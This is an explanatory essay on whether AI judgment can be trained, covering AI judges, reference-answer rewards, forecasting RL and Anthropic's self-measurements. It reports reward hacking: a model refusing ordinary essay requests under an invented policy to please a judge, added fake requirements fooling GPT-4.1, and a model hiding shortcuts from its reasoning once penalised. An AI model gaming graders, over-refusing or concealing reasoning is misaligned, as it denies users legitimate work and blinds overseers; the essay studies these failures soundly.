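A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a score might catch the unsupported claim about the database. Liu, Yu and colleagues first trained such judges to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for predicting its scores accurately. Chat models trained with these judges got higher and higher scores from the gold-standard judge, including on new prompts.

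The researchers then read the answers and found that a model with 8 billion parameters had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for an essay on good habits. It claimed that a policy forbade the request, made up that policy, and added an assessment praising its own refusal. All 100 answers they inspected followed this strategy. The gold-standard judge kept giving high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn about the pattern.

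The strategy also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 rated the model's answers higher than those of a standard competitor about 90% of the time, which placed the model above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. Another version, trained by a judge that compared pairs of answers, added requirements to the user's request that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as part of the request and marked the other answer down. Earlier sections cited gains on similar benchmarks, such as R1's on the original Arena-Hard. Those gains may well be real, but an AI judge's score can't establish this unless somebody also reads the answers.

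Reasoning made it harder for the models in training to exploit the judges, especially when the judges reasoned at length. Training a judge on the gold standard's reasoning mattered even more. Among judges with 4 billion parameters, one trained without that reasoning agreed with the gold standard almost as often as one trained with it (85.1 compared with 85.9). But chat models exploited the judge trained without it in the same way as judges that didn't reason. Giving a rubric to a judge that didn't reason raised its agreement with the gold standard but didn't prevent exploitation.

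The experiment probably exaggerates the danger for a careful developer, who would notice if a chatbot refused to write essays. Advice that sounds sensible but turns out badly would be much harder to notice.

### Rewards from a reference answer

Grading becomes easier when an expert has already written a good answer. In *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave AI graders exam questions from subjects such as medicine, law and economics, along with the official answers. Simple rules could easily check only 45% of those answers, because the rest were too long or could be worded in several ways. But two different AI models almost always agreed on whether a response matched the official answer. Using a small grader of this kind, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model that beat much larger ones by up to 8 percentage points.

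Another method leaves out the grader. The model reasons about a question, and the trainer then calculates how probable the expert's answer has become. JEPO, which Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, treats the reasoning as a hidden step between the question and the answer. The probability of the answer is then an average over all the lines of reasoning the model might follow. By Jensen's inequality,

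log(average probability of the answer) ≥ average of log(probability of the answer)

The right-hand side is easier to work with because each line of reasoning contributes its own term. Suppose the expert's answer is "Test the database under load first." The model gives this answer a probability of 0.4 after reasoning about busy days and 0.01 after reasoning only about the tests. The terms are the natural logs of these probabilities, −0.9 and −4.6, so training makes the model more likely to reason about busy days. A related method, VeriFree, also trains a model to make the reference answer more probable without using a verifier.

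JEPO did as well as RLVR on mathematics with checkable answers. It did better on data that included long proofs, because RLVR could use only the part of the data with short answers. The researchers measured this improvement by how closely the model's answers resembled the references and by the probability it assigned to those references, so the result doesn't establish that more of its proofs were valid.

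These methods work only where somebody has written a good answer, and they can penalize an equally good one that differs from it. An expert can write the answer after the outcome is known, using information an ordinary grader doesn't have. For example, an engineer who has investigated an outage can write the advice that would have prevented it, and training can then favor reasoning that reaches this advice from what was known before the outage.

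### Hiding a checkable fact in the task

A trainer can sometimes redesign an open-ended task so that it contains something to check. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, do this in four steps:

1. The environment chooses a secret fact and records it.
2. The model does the original task, such as writing a summary, under conditions that depend on the secret.
3. Players try to work out the secret from the finished work alone.
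4. A program compares their guesses with the record and assigns rewards.

Their version resembles a party game in which players try to find a spy. Several copies of a model summarize the same document, but one copy, the spy, gets the document with important passages missing. The copies then read all the summaries and vote on which copy is the spy. A correct vote earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Copies also earn more when their summaries attract less suspicion, which rewards summaries that show a full understanding of the document.

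Suppose there are five players, and the spy gets three votes while one of the four informed players gets two. The informed players average 0.5 votes each, so the spy is 2.5 votes above their average and gets a reward of −2.5. The informed players split +2.5 equally, which gives them 0.625 each. If both parts of the reward have equal weight, each informed player then loses one point per vote above the 0.5 average or gains one point per vote below it. The one with two votes ends up with −0.875 and the other three with +1.125 each, so the rewards for all five players sum to zero.

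An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way won 75% of comparisons on summaries and 77% on creative writing, far more than earlier self-improvement methods did. Summaries that received more votes tended to be worse, which suggests that the game measures something useful.

However, only the voters' reward is fully checkable. The writers' reward depends on what the voters find suspicious, so the voters are still AI judges. Training them against a known answer should make them more accurate, but it doesn't ensure that the writers learn everything a reader would want, because a misleading summary can still prove that its writer saw the whole document.

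In the retries example, a trainer could give most copies of a model a full description of a company's systems but leave the database's capacity out of one copy's description. Good players would learn to use this information in their advice. The game would not show whether that advice was right, because its hidden answer is which copies were given the capacity, not what would happen next month.

### Scores that come before the consequences

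Like a value function, a grader can reward foresight only to the extent that it can predict consequences itself. A judge that can recognize that retries can overload a database can train a model to consider this, which may be valuable. If the rubric doesn't cover the danger and the judge doesn't recognize it, advice that ignores it gets full marks. The chatbot that misled customers about televisions exploited the same weakness in their immediate ratings. The next section covers scoring predictions against real outcomes, which avoids this weakness.

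A trainer might instead reward good reasoning, for example by penalizing a model when its written reasoning shows it taking a shortcut. This would address Johnson and colleagues' complaint that training usually ignores how a model reaches its answers, but it can backfire. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

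Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61% during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so penalizing the reasoning probably caused the change.

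Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. The same thing could happen with judgment. If a grader penalizes reasoning that sounds reckless, the model may stop writing down its reckless thoughts but still make the same decisions. Developers would then lose one of their few ways to find out why a model raised the retry limit.

### Questions that no outcome settles

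Waiting a month would reveal whether the retries did any harm, but not whether Willa was right to put her children's relationship before the money they were quarrelling about. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. When an answer is uncertain only because information is missing, a verifier could check it with that information, but when people simply disagree, more information doesn't produce a single correct answer.

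Training on people's preferences can turn such a disagreement into near-certainty. Suppose 60% of raters prefer advice to keep the peace and 40% prefer advice to insist on the money. An accurate reward model will score the first kind of advice 0.41 points higher, since that is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4. If the language model then trains to maximize its score, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point, it ends up with

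new odds = old odds × e^(difference in score / strength of penalty)

Although the raters were divided, a model that started out giving each kind of advice half the time would end up recommending peace 98% of the time with a penalty strength of 0.1.

The researcher Wei Dai has long argued that philosophical questions, including those about values, are especially difficult for AI because nobody knows how to turn good philosophy into a reward. People make slow progress on these questions without understanding what makes their reasoning work. A developer can train a model to produce arguments that people find convincing, but those arguments may be unsound. Meanwhile, AI speeds up fields with quick feedback, so technology may advance faster than people's understanding of how to use it well.

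The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a similar concern about using AI for safety research. Experiments can reveal errors in empirical work, but people have to judge conceptual work more by its arguments, so a model could produce conceptual work that seems good to its evaluators but is wrong. Carlsmith suggests that researchers could test their training and oversight methods on questions with checkable answers, then use them on questions that lack them. The plan is reasonable, but it depends on transfer from the first kind of question to the second, and the evidence for that is mixed.

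One reply is that experts often agree even when no outcome can prove them right. Most doctors would agree that a patient should hear about a serious risk before an operation, and a developer can train a model on that without settling any philosophical question. The close agreement that Su and colleagues found gives this reply only limited support, because their graders only had to compare responses with an official answer. Experts are also least likely to agree on new questions, such as how much authority to give an AI agent, and those who do agree can all be making the same mistake.

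Another reply is that criticizing a solution is easier than coming up with one. Somebody who can't say what Willa should do may still notice that a proposed compromise ignores one of her children. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies this idea to training on tasks whose requirements are hard to formalize. It has a language model search each solution for errors instead of judging whether the solution is correct, because finding one specific error is easier than certifying that there are none. This could help with the faults that rubrics miss, since nobody has to list them in advance. But if the search finds no errors in two pieces of advice, one favoring the money and the other the peace, it gives no reason to prefer either.

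Developers can also write down principles and train a model to follow them. Anthropic's Constitutional AI uses a fixed list of principles to guide training, and OpenAI taught o1 its safety rules. People can read, debate and change written principles, which is hardly possible with the parameters of a reward model. But principles can conflict, and a grader still has to decide whether an answer follows them, so a model can learn to cite a principle without acting on it.

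The most useful principles may be those that let the people affected decide what matters most. A model can explain to Willa what she would give up with each choice and ask which matters more to her. Raters who disagree about whether money or peace is more important might still agree that this is good advice. An agent can also follow a rule to ask before making a change that could harm other people. That rule would have prevented the fifty retries only if the agent had foreseen that they could do harm.

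## Forecasting as foresight that can be scored

A grader can score a forecast against what happened, but has to score advice before anyone knows how it will turn out. If an engineer puts the chance of an outage in January at 70%, everyone knows by February whether there was one, and the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Forecasting is therefore the strongest counterexample to the claim that judgment can't be checked. Researchers have trained models on real outcomes with good results, and in 2026 the best AI forecasters roughly matched professionals. It is less clear whether skill at predicting elections or car sales helps an agent foresee the effects of its own actions.

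### Why honest probabilities score best

The Brier score, which an earlier section used to make a model state its confidence accurately, also works for events. For a yes-or-no event it is

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she states a probability q, she should expect a score of

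0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)²

The last term is zero only if she states 70%, so she can't gain by exaggerating or hedging.

| Stated forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The remaining 0.21 comes from the event's uncertainty. She can lower it only by learning something that moves her belief closer to 0% or 100%, so the score rewards research as well as honesty. A reward for picking the right side would give forecasts of 51% and 100% the same score. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that models trained with such right-or-wrong rewards will be overconfident.

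A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. In this example, someone who says 90% scores better than the honest forecaster 70% of the time, and it would take about 165 such questions to show reliably that honesty is better. Chance also limits how well anyone can do, since nobody can foresee the roll of a die. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, considers where this limit places forecasting between verifiable and unverifiable tasks.

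Standard GRPO distorts the incentive to forecast honestly. Suppose the true chance is 70% and the model makes two attempts, stating 60% and 80%. If the event happens, the 80% forecast scores better by 0.12. If it doesn't, the 60% forecast scores better by 0.28. Their average scores are equal (0.7 × 0.12 = 0.3 × 0.28), as they should be, because both are 10 points off. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which in a group of two always turns the advantages into +1 and −1. The 80% forecast then gets +1 70% of the time and −1 30% of the time, so training favors it. Training would favor a forecast of 100% over 80% for the same reason, so the model moves toward certainty.

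Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of a model's forecasts fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis in *AlphaBet* to questions with more than two possible outcomes. They found that the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's top-rated outcome was correct, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the damage.

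### Past events as stored outcomes

Waiting for events would make training impractically slow, but a trainer can use past events instead. A language model's training data end at some date, so the model may still have to forecast last year's events even though their outcomes are on record. The trainer picks a date, shows the model only articles from before that date, asks what will happen next, and scores the forecast immediately.

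Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, used language models to write forecasting questions automatically. One model read about 248,000 news articles and drafted three questions from each, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. Another model discarded questions that were ambiguous or that the article didn't settle. About 52,000 of the 745,000 drafts remained.

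The main danger is that the answer leaks into the question. More than 40% of the questions that had passed the earlier filters contained the answer outright. When the researchers trained a model on unfiltered questions, it became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for such hints. A model learned more from 10,000 fully filtered questions than from 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

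Some leaks are harder to see. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search limited to earlier dates that still returned an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College, which was relevant to the query only because of what happened on January 6, 2021. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. If a trainer collects only resolved questions, any question of the form "Will this happen before 2030?" must have resolved yes, since a no would still be years away. Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their 2025 test by keeping only questions whose original closing date had passed.

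Live training removes these leaks because nobody knows the answers yet. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models forecast hundreds of events each evening, such as the next day's highest temperature in Dallas. The next evening they collected the outcomes and updated the models. Three small models improved over eight days of this training. But even with a one-day horizon, the researchers had to discard about 36% of the questions because the outcomes weren't available in time.

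Even with stored outcomes, a model's training cutoff limits how far ahead it can practise forecasting. If its training data ended a year ago, it can practise on questions that took up to a year to resolve. Practising ten-year forecasts this way would require training data that ended at least ten years ago.

### Results of the training

Three studies tested models on questions that resolved after the last events used in training. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used about 5,000 generated questions and based the reward on the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which is another proper scoring rule. The other two studies based the reward on the Brier score. Ye and colleagues also let their model search for its own evidence and had it forecast each event on several dates.

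| Study | Model | Test | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 14 billion parameters | 1,265 questions from Polymarket, a betting site | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 32 billion parameters | 293 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site | 0.247 | 0.179 |
| Ye and colleagues, 2026 | 106 billion parameters | 230 events, many with several possible outcomes | 0.731 | 0.626 |

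(The scores in the last row are higher because they add up the errors for every possible outcome. Equal probabilities for all outcomes would have scored 0.771.)

Before training, the 32-billion-parameter model was barely better than always guessing 50%, but after training it beat an untrained model seven times its size. The 14-billion-parameter model scored better than OpenAI's o1, at 0.202, but well behind Polymarket's prices, at 0.151. Its forecasts still contained information that the prices lacked. In a simulation with one small bet on every question, it earned $52 on $433 of stakes, almost entirely from questions where the market price was close to 50%.

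Chandak and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to name an outcome itself and estimate its probability. They first used the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which gives a guess with a 10% chance of being right an expected reward of at most 0.01. The model answered "Unknown" to about 40% of the questions. Adding a point for each correct answer raised that maximum to 0.11 and cut the "Unknown" answers to about 4%. On 302 questions from May to August 2025, the trained model's probabilities scored better than those of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

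The training also made the model's confidence more accurate on three benchmarks of factual knowledge and reasoning that did not involve forecasting. This is some of the best evidence that practice on one checkable part of judgment improves another, though only one that is also easy to check.

### Comparisons with skilled people

Metaculus runs regular tournaments in which a team of the ten best AI forecasters, or bots, competes with ten professionals. The scores below are the bot team's average head-to-head scores per question, where zero means the teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists them all.

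| Season | Bot team's score | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The improvement between 2025 and 2026 is far too large to be luck, but the last two results don't show that the teams are equal. The summer difference had a p-value of 0.935, which implies the true gap could be about six points in either direction. In spring, according to Metaculus, the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. Individual professionals also kept an advantage that isn't visible in the team scores. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

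The second comparison involves superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from them on the institute's benchmark. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

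Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim that AI systems have even matched human forecasters. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the people in the 2024 exercise worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update do better. It also suspects that AI systems copy the market. In an earlier test by the institute, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt.

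The Metaculus results address the first objection fairly well, because professionals and bots forecast the same questions in the same season and the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. The concern about copying is more relevant to foresight. An AI system can do well in a tournament by finding out what informed people already expect, but no prediction market covers whether fifty retries will bring down one company's database.

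### Better models, better research, or training

The best forecasting systems combine a general model with a scaffold, a program that guides the model through research and often averages several forecasts. Better models have driven much of the progress. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (March 2026), the forecasting company Mantic writes that the most successful systems until then had used general models that, as far as it knew, nobody had trained specifically to forecast.

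Scaffolds have also become more important. Metaculus enters its own bots, which give different models the same simple prompt and a news summary. One of them won in the first quarter of 2025, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) estimates that general models are about six months behind the specialized systems.

Mantic measured how much training improves a single model's forecasts. It trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 resolved questions, providing research gathered by Mantic's agents and tools for building probability distributions. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models. Without the research and tools, training added only 3 points, and the trained model never reached the score of the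 untrained model that had them. Some of the training questions came from months after the test questions, so the model may have learned hints about how events had developed.

Training could help a model find better evidence or use evidence better. Ye and colleagues separated these effects by having the original and trained models forecast from each other's articles. The trained model's articles improved the score by 0.014 to 0.016, and its better use of the same articles improved it by 0.058 to 0.060. About four-fifths of the gain came from weighing evidence, which is closer to judgment than searching is.

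If general models forecast this well without special training, some foresight must come from pretraining, RLVR on other tasks, or both. This counts against a strong version of the claim that foresight lags when models are trained on skills. But developers rarely disclose everything they train on, and none of these comparisons isolates the effect of training on mathematics and code.

Another explanation is that forecasting needs less judgment than people thought. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) changed his mind after arguing a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He still thinks AI generally has worse judgment than people. But human forecasters often use judgment in place of analysis they don't have time to do, and an AI agent can do a week of that analysis in half an hour. An agent from Preseen, a company he works with, read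 election results in Amharic to answer one question. On this view, some of what looked like foresight was a substitute for analysis, which an AI with narrow skills can do wherever the relevant records exist.

### Forecasting the results of one's own actions

Tournament organizers need questions that resolve clearly and soon. In spring 2026, Metaculus asked forecasters about two events they had no part in: how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a public offering by mid-March.

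An agent deciding whether to raise the retry limit needs a forecast for each choice, but we can score only the forecast for the choice it makes. *Narrow Decision Models* gives the example of sending a message to one of several units. The result shows whether that unit was the right one, but if it wasn't, nobody learns which one would have been.

This leaves some errors uncorrected. Suppose an agent acts only when it estimates less than a 5% chance of harm. If it underestimates a danger, it will act and eventually learn of its mistake when harm occurs, but if it overestimates a danger, it will never act and so never find out. An agent trained on its own record could therefore stay too cautious about some things indefinitely.

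Old records help with this only in part. A company could ask a model to predict whether each past code change led to an outage within 30 days, which would be good practice for an agent thinking about retries. But engineers make risky changes mostly where they expect them to be safe, as with the services that had a spare database, so the model might be far too optimistic about services without one.

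A score for accurate forecasts can reward bad actions if the forecaster can affect the outcome. The expected Brier score of an honest forecast is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the event. This is 0.21 for an action with a 30% chance of causing an outage, and 0, a perfect score, for an action that is certain to cause one. Of these two actions, an agent rewarded only for accurate forecasts would do best to cause the outage and predict it. To avoid this, a trainer could have one model forecast and another act, or reward good outcomes much more heavily than good forecasts.

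### Conditional questions, trials and replayed games

Several companies let people ask an AI forecaster what will happen if they do something. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year before his November 2026 article and found that the models of the time were significantly worse at them than at ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions but expected it to improve gradually.

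Even an accurate conditional forecast may not be an estimate of what an action would cause. Alexander's example asks whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. It may well be, because a bad economy helped them win, but we can't infer from this what voting for them would do. For the same reason, the chance of an outage was 22% on a day when the limit happened to be high, but 7% if someone raised it on any given day.

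One remedy is to include more conditions, such as the state of the economy before the vote. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a team of people but manageable for an AI system. At least one company has tried something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. The method also depends on including the conditions that matter, so a forecast about the retries would still be wrong if it left out busy days.

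When a company can repeat an action, random assignment avoids the problem and lets the company score forecasts for both choices. It also tests a cautious agent's predictions of harm, because the company sometimes takes the action the agent would have avoided. But somebody has to accept the harm when those predictions are correct.

Researchers can test harmful decisions in a game without hurting anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilizations, to compare ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it as often as they like, so they can observe what each decision causes. Alexander concedes that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but sees no obvious reason why the three kinds of forecast should differ in difficulty by a different amount there. The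 experiment could at least show whether a model understands the distinction between them.

### Rare disasters and distant effects

The Brier score barely penalizes mistakes about rare events. Suppose a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance and a model estimates 1 in 10,000. The error adds less than 0.000001 to the model's expected penalty. Estimating 80% for an event with a 70% chance adds 0.01, more than 12,000 times as much. Training on a mixture of such questions therefore barely rewards accuracy about the disaster, even before accounting for how rarely one occurs.

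The logarithmic score is much better in this respect, because it penalizes the mistake about the disaster about a twentieth as much as the other one. But Mantic found that training was less stable with the logarithmic score than with the Brier score, possibly because a single surprise can bring an enormous penalty. *Future-as-Label* restricted forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9% for stability, so its model couldn't have given a probability of 1 in 10,000.

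Forecasts about distant events cannot be scored yet. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked one AI forecaster whether respiratory infections in the United States would fall by half by 2040. It consulted 212 sources in five minutes, charged $8 and gave a probability of 7%. A second system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three could have relied on the same evidence and made the same mistake.

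Researchers can check whether long-range forecasts at least agree with one another. If a model predicts that one event would guarantee another, it shouldn't give the first a higher probability than the second. *OpenForecaster*, a summary of the work by Chandak and colleagues, reports that training reduced most contradictions of this kind in forecasts for 2025 to 2028, but made the model less consistent between questions and their exact opposites. Consistency is also a weak test, since forecasts can agree with one another and still be wrong.

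The poor record of forecasts about AI suggests that methods which rely on past frequencies work badly in unfamiliar situations. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI then solved one. A single surprise at 5% proves little, but repeated errors in the same direction are stronger evidence.

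Tournaments also don't test whether forecasters can work out what to ask, because someone else has already chosen the questions. Nobody asks an agent repairing a program about the database, and if the agent doesn't think to ask, its skill at assigning probabilities won't help. De Neufville makes a related point, that people making decisions need to know why something is likely and what would change it, and have to explore many alternatives. Chandak's open-ended questions are a step in this direction, because they require a model to come up with possible answers. A trainer could go further and have an agent list what might go wrong before it acts, then score the list against what actually went wrong. None of the training studies described here scored a model on whether it asked the right questions.

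## Whether the gap between skill and judgment is growing

In 2026, AI forecasters became roughly as good as professionals at forecasting, which is one part of judgment. The other parts could still be falling behind skill, because skill has also been improving very quickly. Researchers would have to measure both in the same models over time to find out, and only a few have tried.

### What a widening gap would mean

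Judgment can improve every year and still fall further behind. Suppose each round of training adds a points to a model's skill. A share t of that gain transfers to judgment, and training aimed directly at judgment adds another b points. Judgment then rises by ta + b, so

change in the gap = a − (ta + b) = a(1 − t) − b

If training raises skill by a points, a fraction t of that gain transfers to judgment, and direct training adds b points to judgment, the gap grows whenever a(1 − t) is greater than b. For example, if a = 10 and t = 0.3, transfer adds 3 points to judgment, so direct training must add more than 7 for the gap to shrink.

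| Share that transfers (t) | Direct training (b) | Gain in judgment | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 5 | +5 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 12 | −2 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 12 | −2 |

In the first row, ten rounds of training would improve the model's judgment by 50 points but also widen the gap between its skill and its judgment by 50 points. Someone who looked only at judgment would see steady progress and miss the growing gap.

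The three numbers can change over time. In the controlled experiments, transfer ranged from negative to substantial, depending on the model and the task. Direct training can make judgment worse, as when a reward treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Gains in skill shrink as models approach the best possible performance on a task. Skill can also make direct training more effective, for instance if models can code well enough to build realistic simulations to practise in.

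Skill and judgment have no common scale. Suppose skill rises from 10 to 20 while judgment rises from 2 to 5. The difference between them grows from 8 to 15, but the ratio of skill to judgment falls from 5 to 4. Whether the gap has widened depends on whether we subtract or divide, and nothing about the two abilities makes either choice the right one.

We can roughly compare models' abilities at different kinds of task by asking whether they are below, level with or above human experts at each, and how that has changed. The comparison is of little use where the experts themselves do badly. For example, people are poor at foreseeing rare disasters, so a model that matches them may still be a poor guide to whether a change is safe.

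### Anthropic's measurements of its own models

The most useful measurements come from a single developer, Anthropic. Its June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, describes how employees get more open-ended work as they gain experience. At first they carry out a task someone else has specified, such as fixing an export button. Later they get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and work out the method themselves. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. Anthropic has good data on the first two kinds of work but only indirect data on the third.

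| Measurement | Earlier result | Later result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | About 3x (May 2025) | About 52x (April 2026) | 4x after four to eight hours |
| Open-ended coding tasks completed | About 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) | None given |
| Choosing a better next step than a researcher who went off course | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) | 50% would be level with the researcher's flawed choice |

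The first row measures an almost purely narrow skill. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 was slightly behind a skilled researcher on this test, and eleven months later Mythos Preview's speed-up was 13 times the researcher's. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

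Open-ended coding tasks have no clear specification, and the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure debugging setting that was causing the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This would normally have taken two or three days.

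A rise of 50 points in six months is strong evidence that models have become better at handling ambiguity. But the success rate is based on ratings by another Claude model, which reads each session and rates whether the agent clearly succeeded without needing correction. The session doesn't include what happens afterwards, so fifty retries that passed the tests in May and brought down a service in June would still count as a success. The mix of tasks also changes over time, which Anthropic mentions as a cause of short-term fluctuations.

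The test of next steps comes closest to measuring judgment. Anthropic took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour. It then showed several Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, decided whether the tested model's next step or the researcher's was better.

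With only 129 moments, the rise from 51% to 64% is about twice its standard error. It is probably real, but the true rise could be anywhere from about 1 to 25 points. The percentages overstate the models' judgment, since almost any different suggestion may look good beside a known mistake. Anthropic therefore ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This figure is biased against the models, because a model that suggests the same strong move as the researcher can't be better.

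Real research includes both good and bad decisions. A model that wins 64% of comparisons when the researcher has gone wrong and 20% when the researcher has chosen well would win half overall only if researchers went wrong in more than two-thirds of their decisions. Anthropic's staff seem unlikely to go wrong that often, so Mythos Preview was probably still worse than they were at choosing what to do next.

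Relative to human experts, the gap widened. Performance at optimizing code rose from just below a skilled researcher's to far above it, while performance at choosing research steps improved but stayed below. Part of the contrast comes from the units, though, because a speed-up has no upper limit and a win rate can't exceed 100%. If each improvement a model finds makes the code 1.5 times as fast, it takes about three improvements to reach 3x and about ten to reach 52x. Measured by the number of improvements, the model's skill grew less than fourfold.

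Models also do well at proposing experiments when they have a score to aim for. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic releases.

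### One curve or two

Anthropic writes that every ability it can measure, including less tangible ones such as code quality, has so far followed the same curve, and that it has not yet seen the curve bend. It suggests that research taste may be another ability that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. On this view, judgment will develop in the same way as skill, but later.

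Ord disagrees, arguing that tasks which are harder to check follow a different curve, one that levels off lower. Anthropic partly concedes the point in its report. It describes large gaps in Claude's judgment when choosing goals, and says it is unclear whether today's training methods could close them. In one of its three scenarios for the future, progress stalls because more computing power and data can't produce the judgment of a great researcher, although Anthropic considers this unlikely.

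The published results can't settle this. If the win rate on next steps follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 100%, the curve through 51% and 64% would reach about 75% after another five months and 84% after ten. If the curve levels off at 70% instead, it would reach 68% and then just under 70%. Chance alone moves a result on 129 moments by about 4 points, so one more measurement might not distinguish the two curves, but a second probably would.

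Even a clear plateau in scores could result from a limit of the test. Anthropic had a model write an ideal next step after seeing a whole session, and treats that model's score as the practical ceiling. If scores stop rising near that ceiling, the test can no longer measure further gains, and the models' judgment may still be improving.

Measuring skill poses a similar problem. METR could say only that Mythos Preview handles software tasks that take people at least 16 hours, because it had few longer tasks to test with. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. When a model's skill exceeds what a test can measure, the test doesn't record further gains, and judgment can appear to be catching up when it isn't.

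The claim about a single curve covers only abilities that somebody can measure, a weakness it shares with Wei's evidence for verifier's law.

### Freelance projects and expert work

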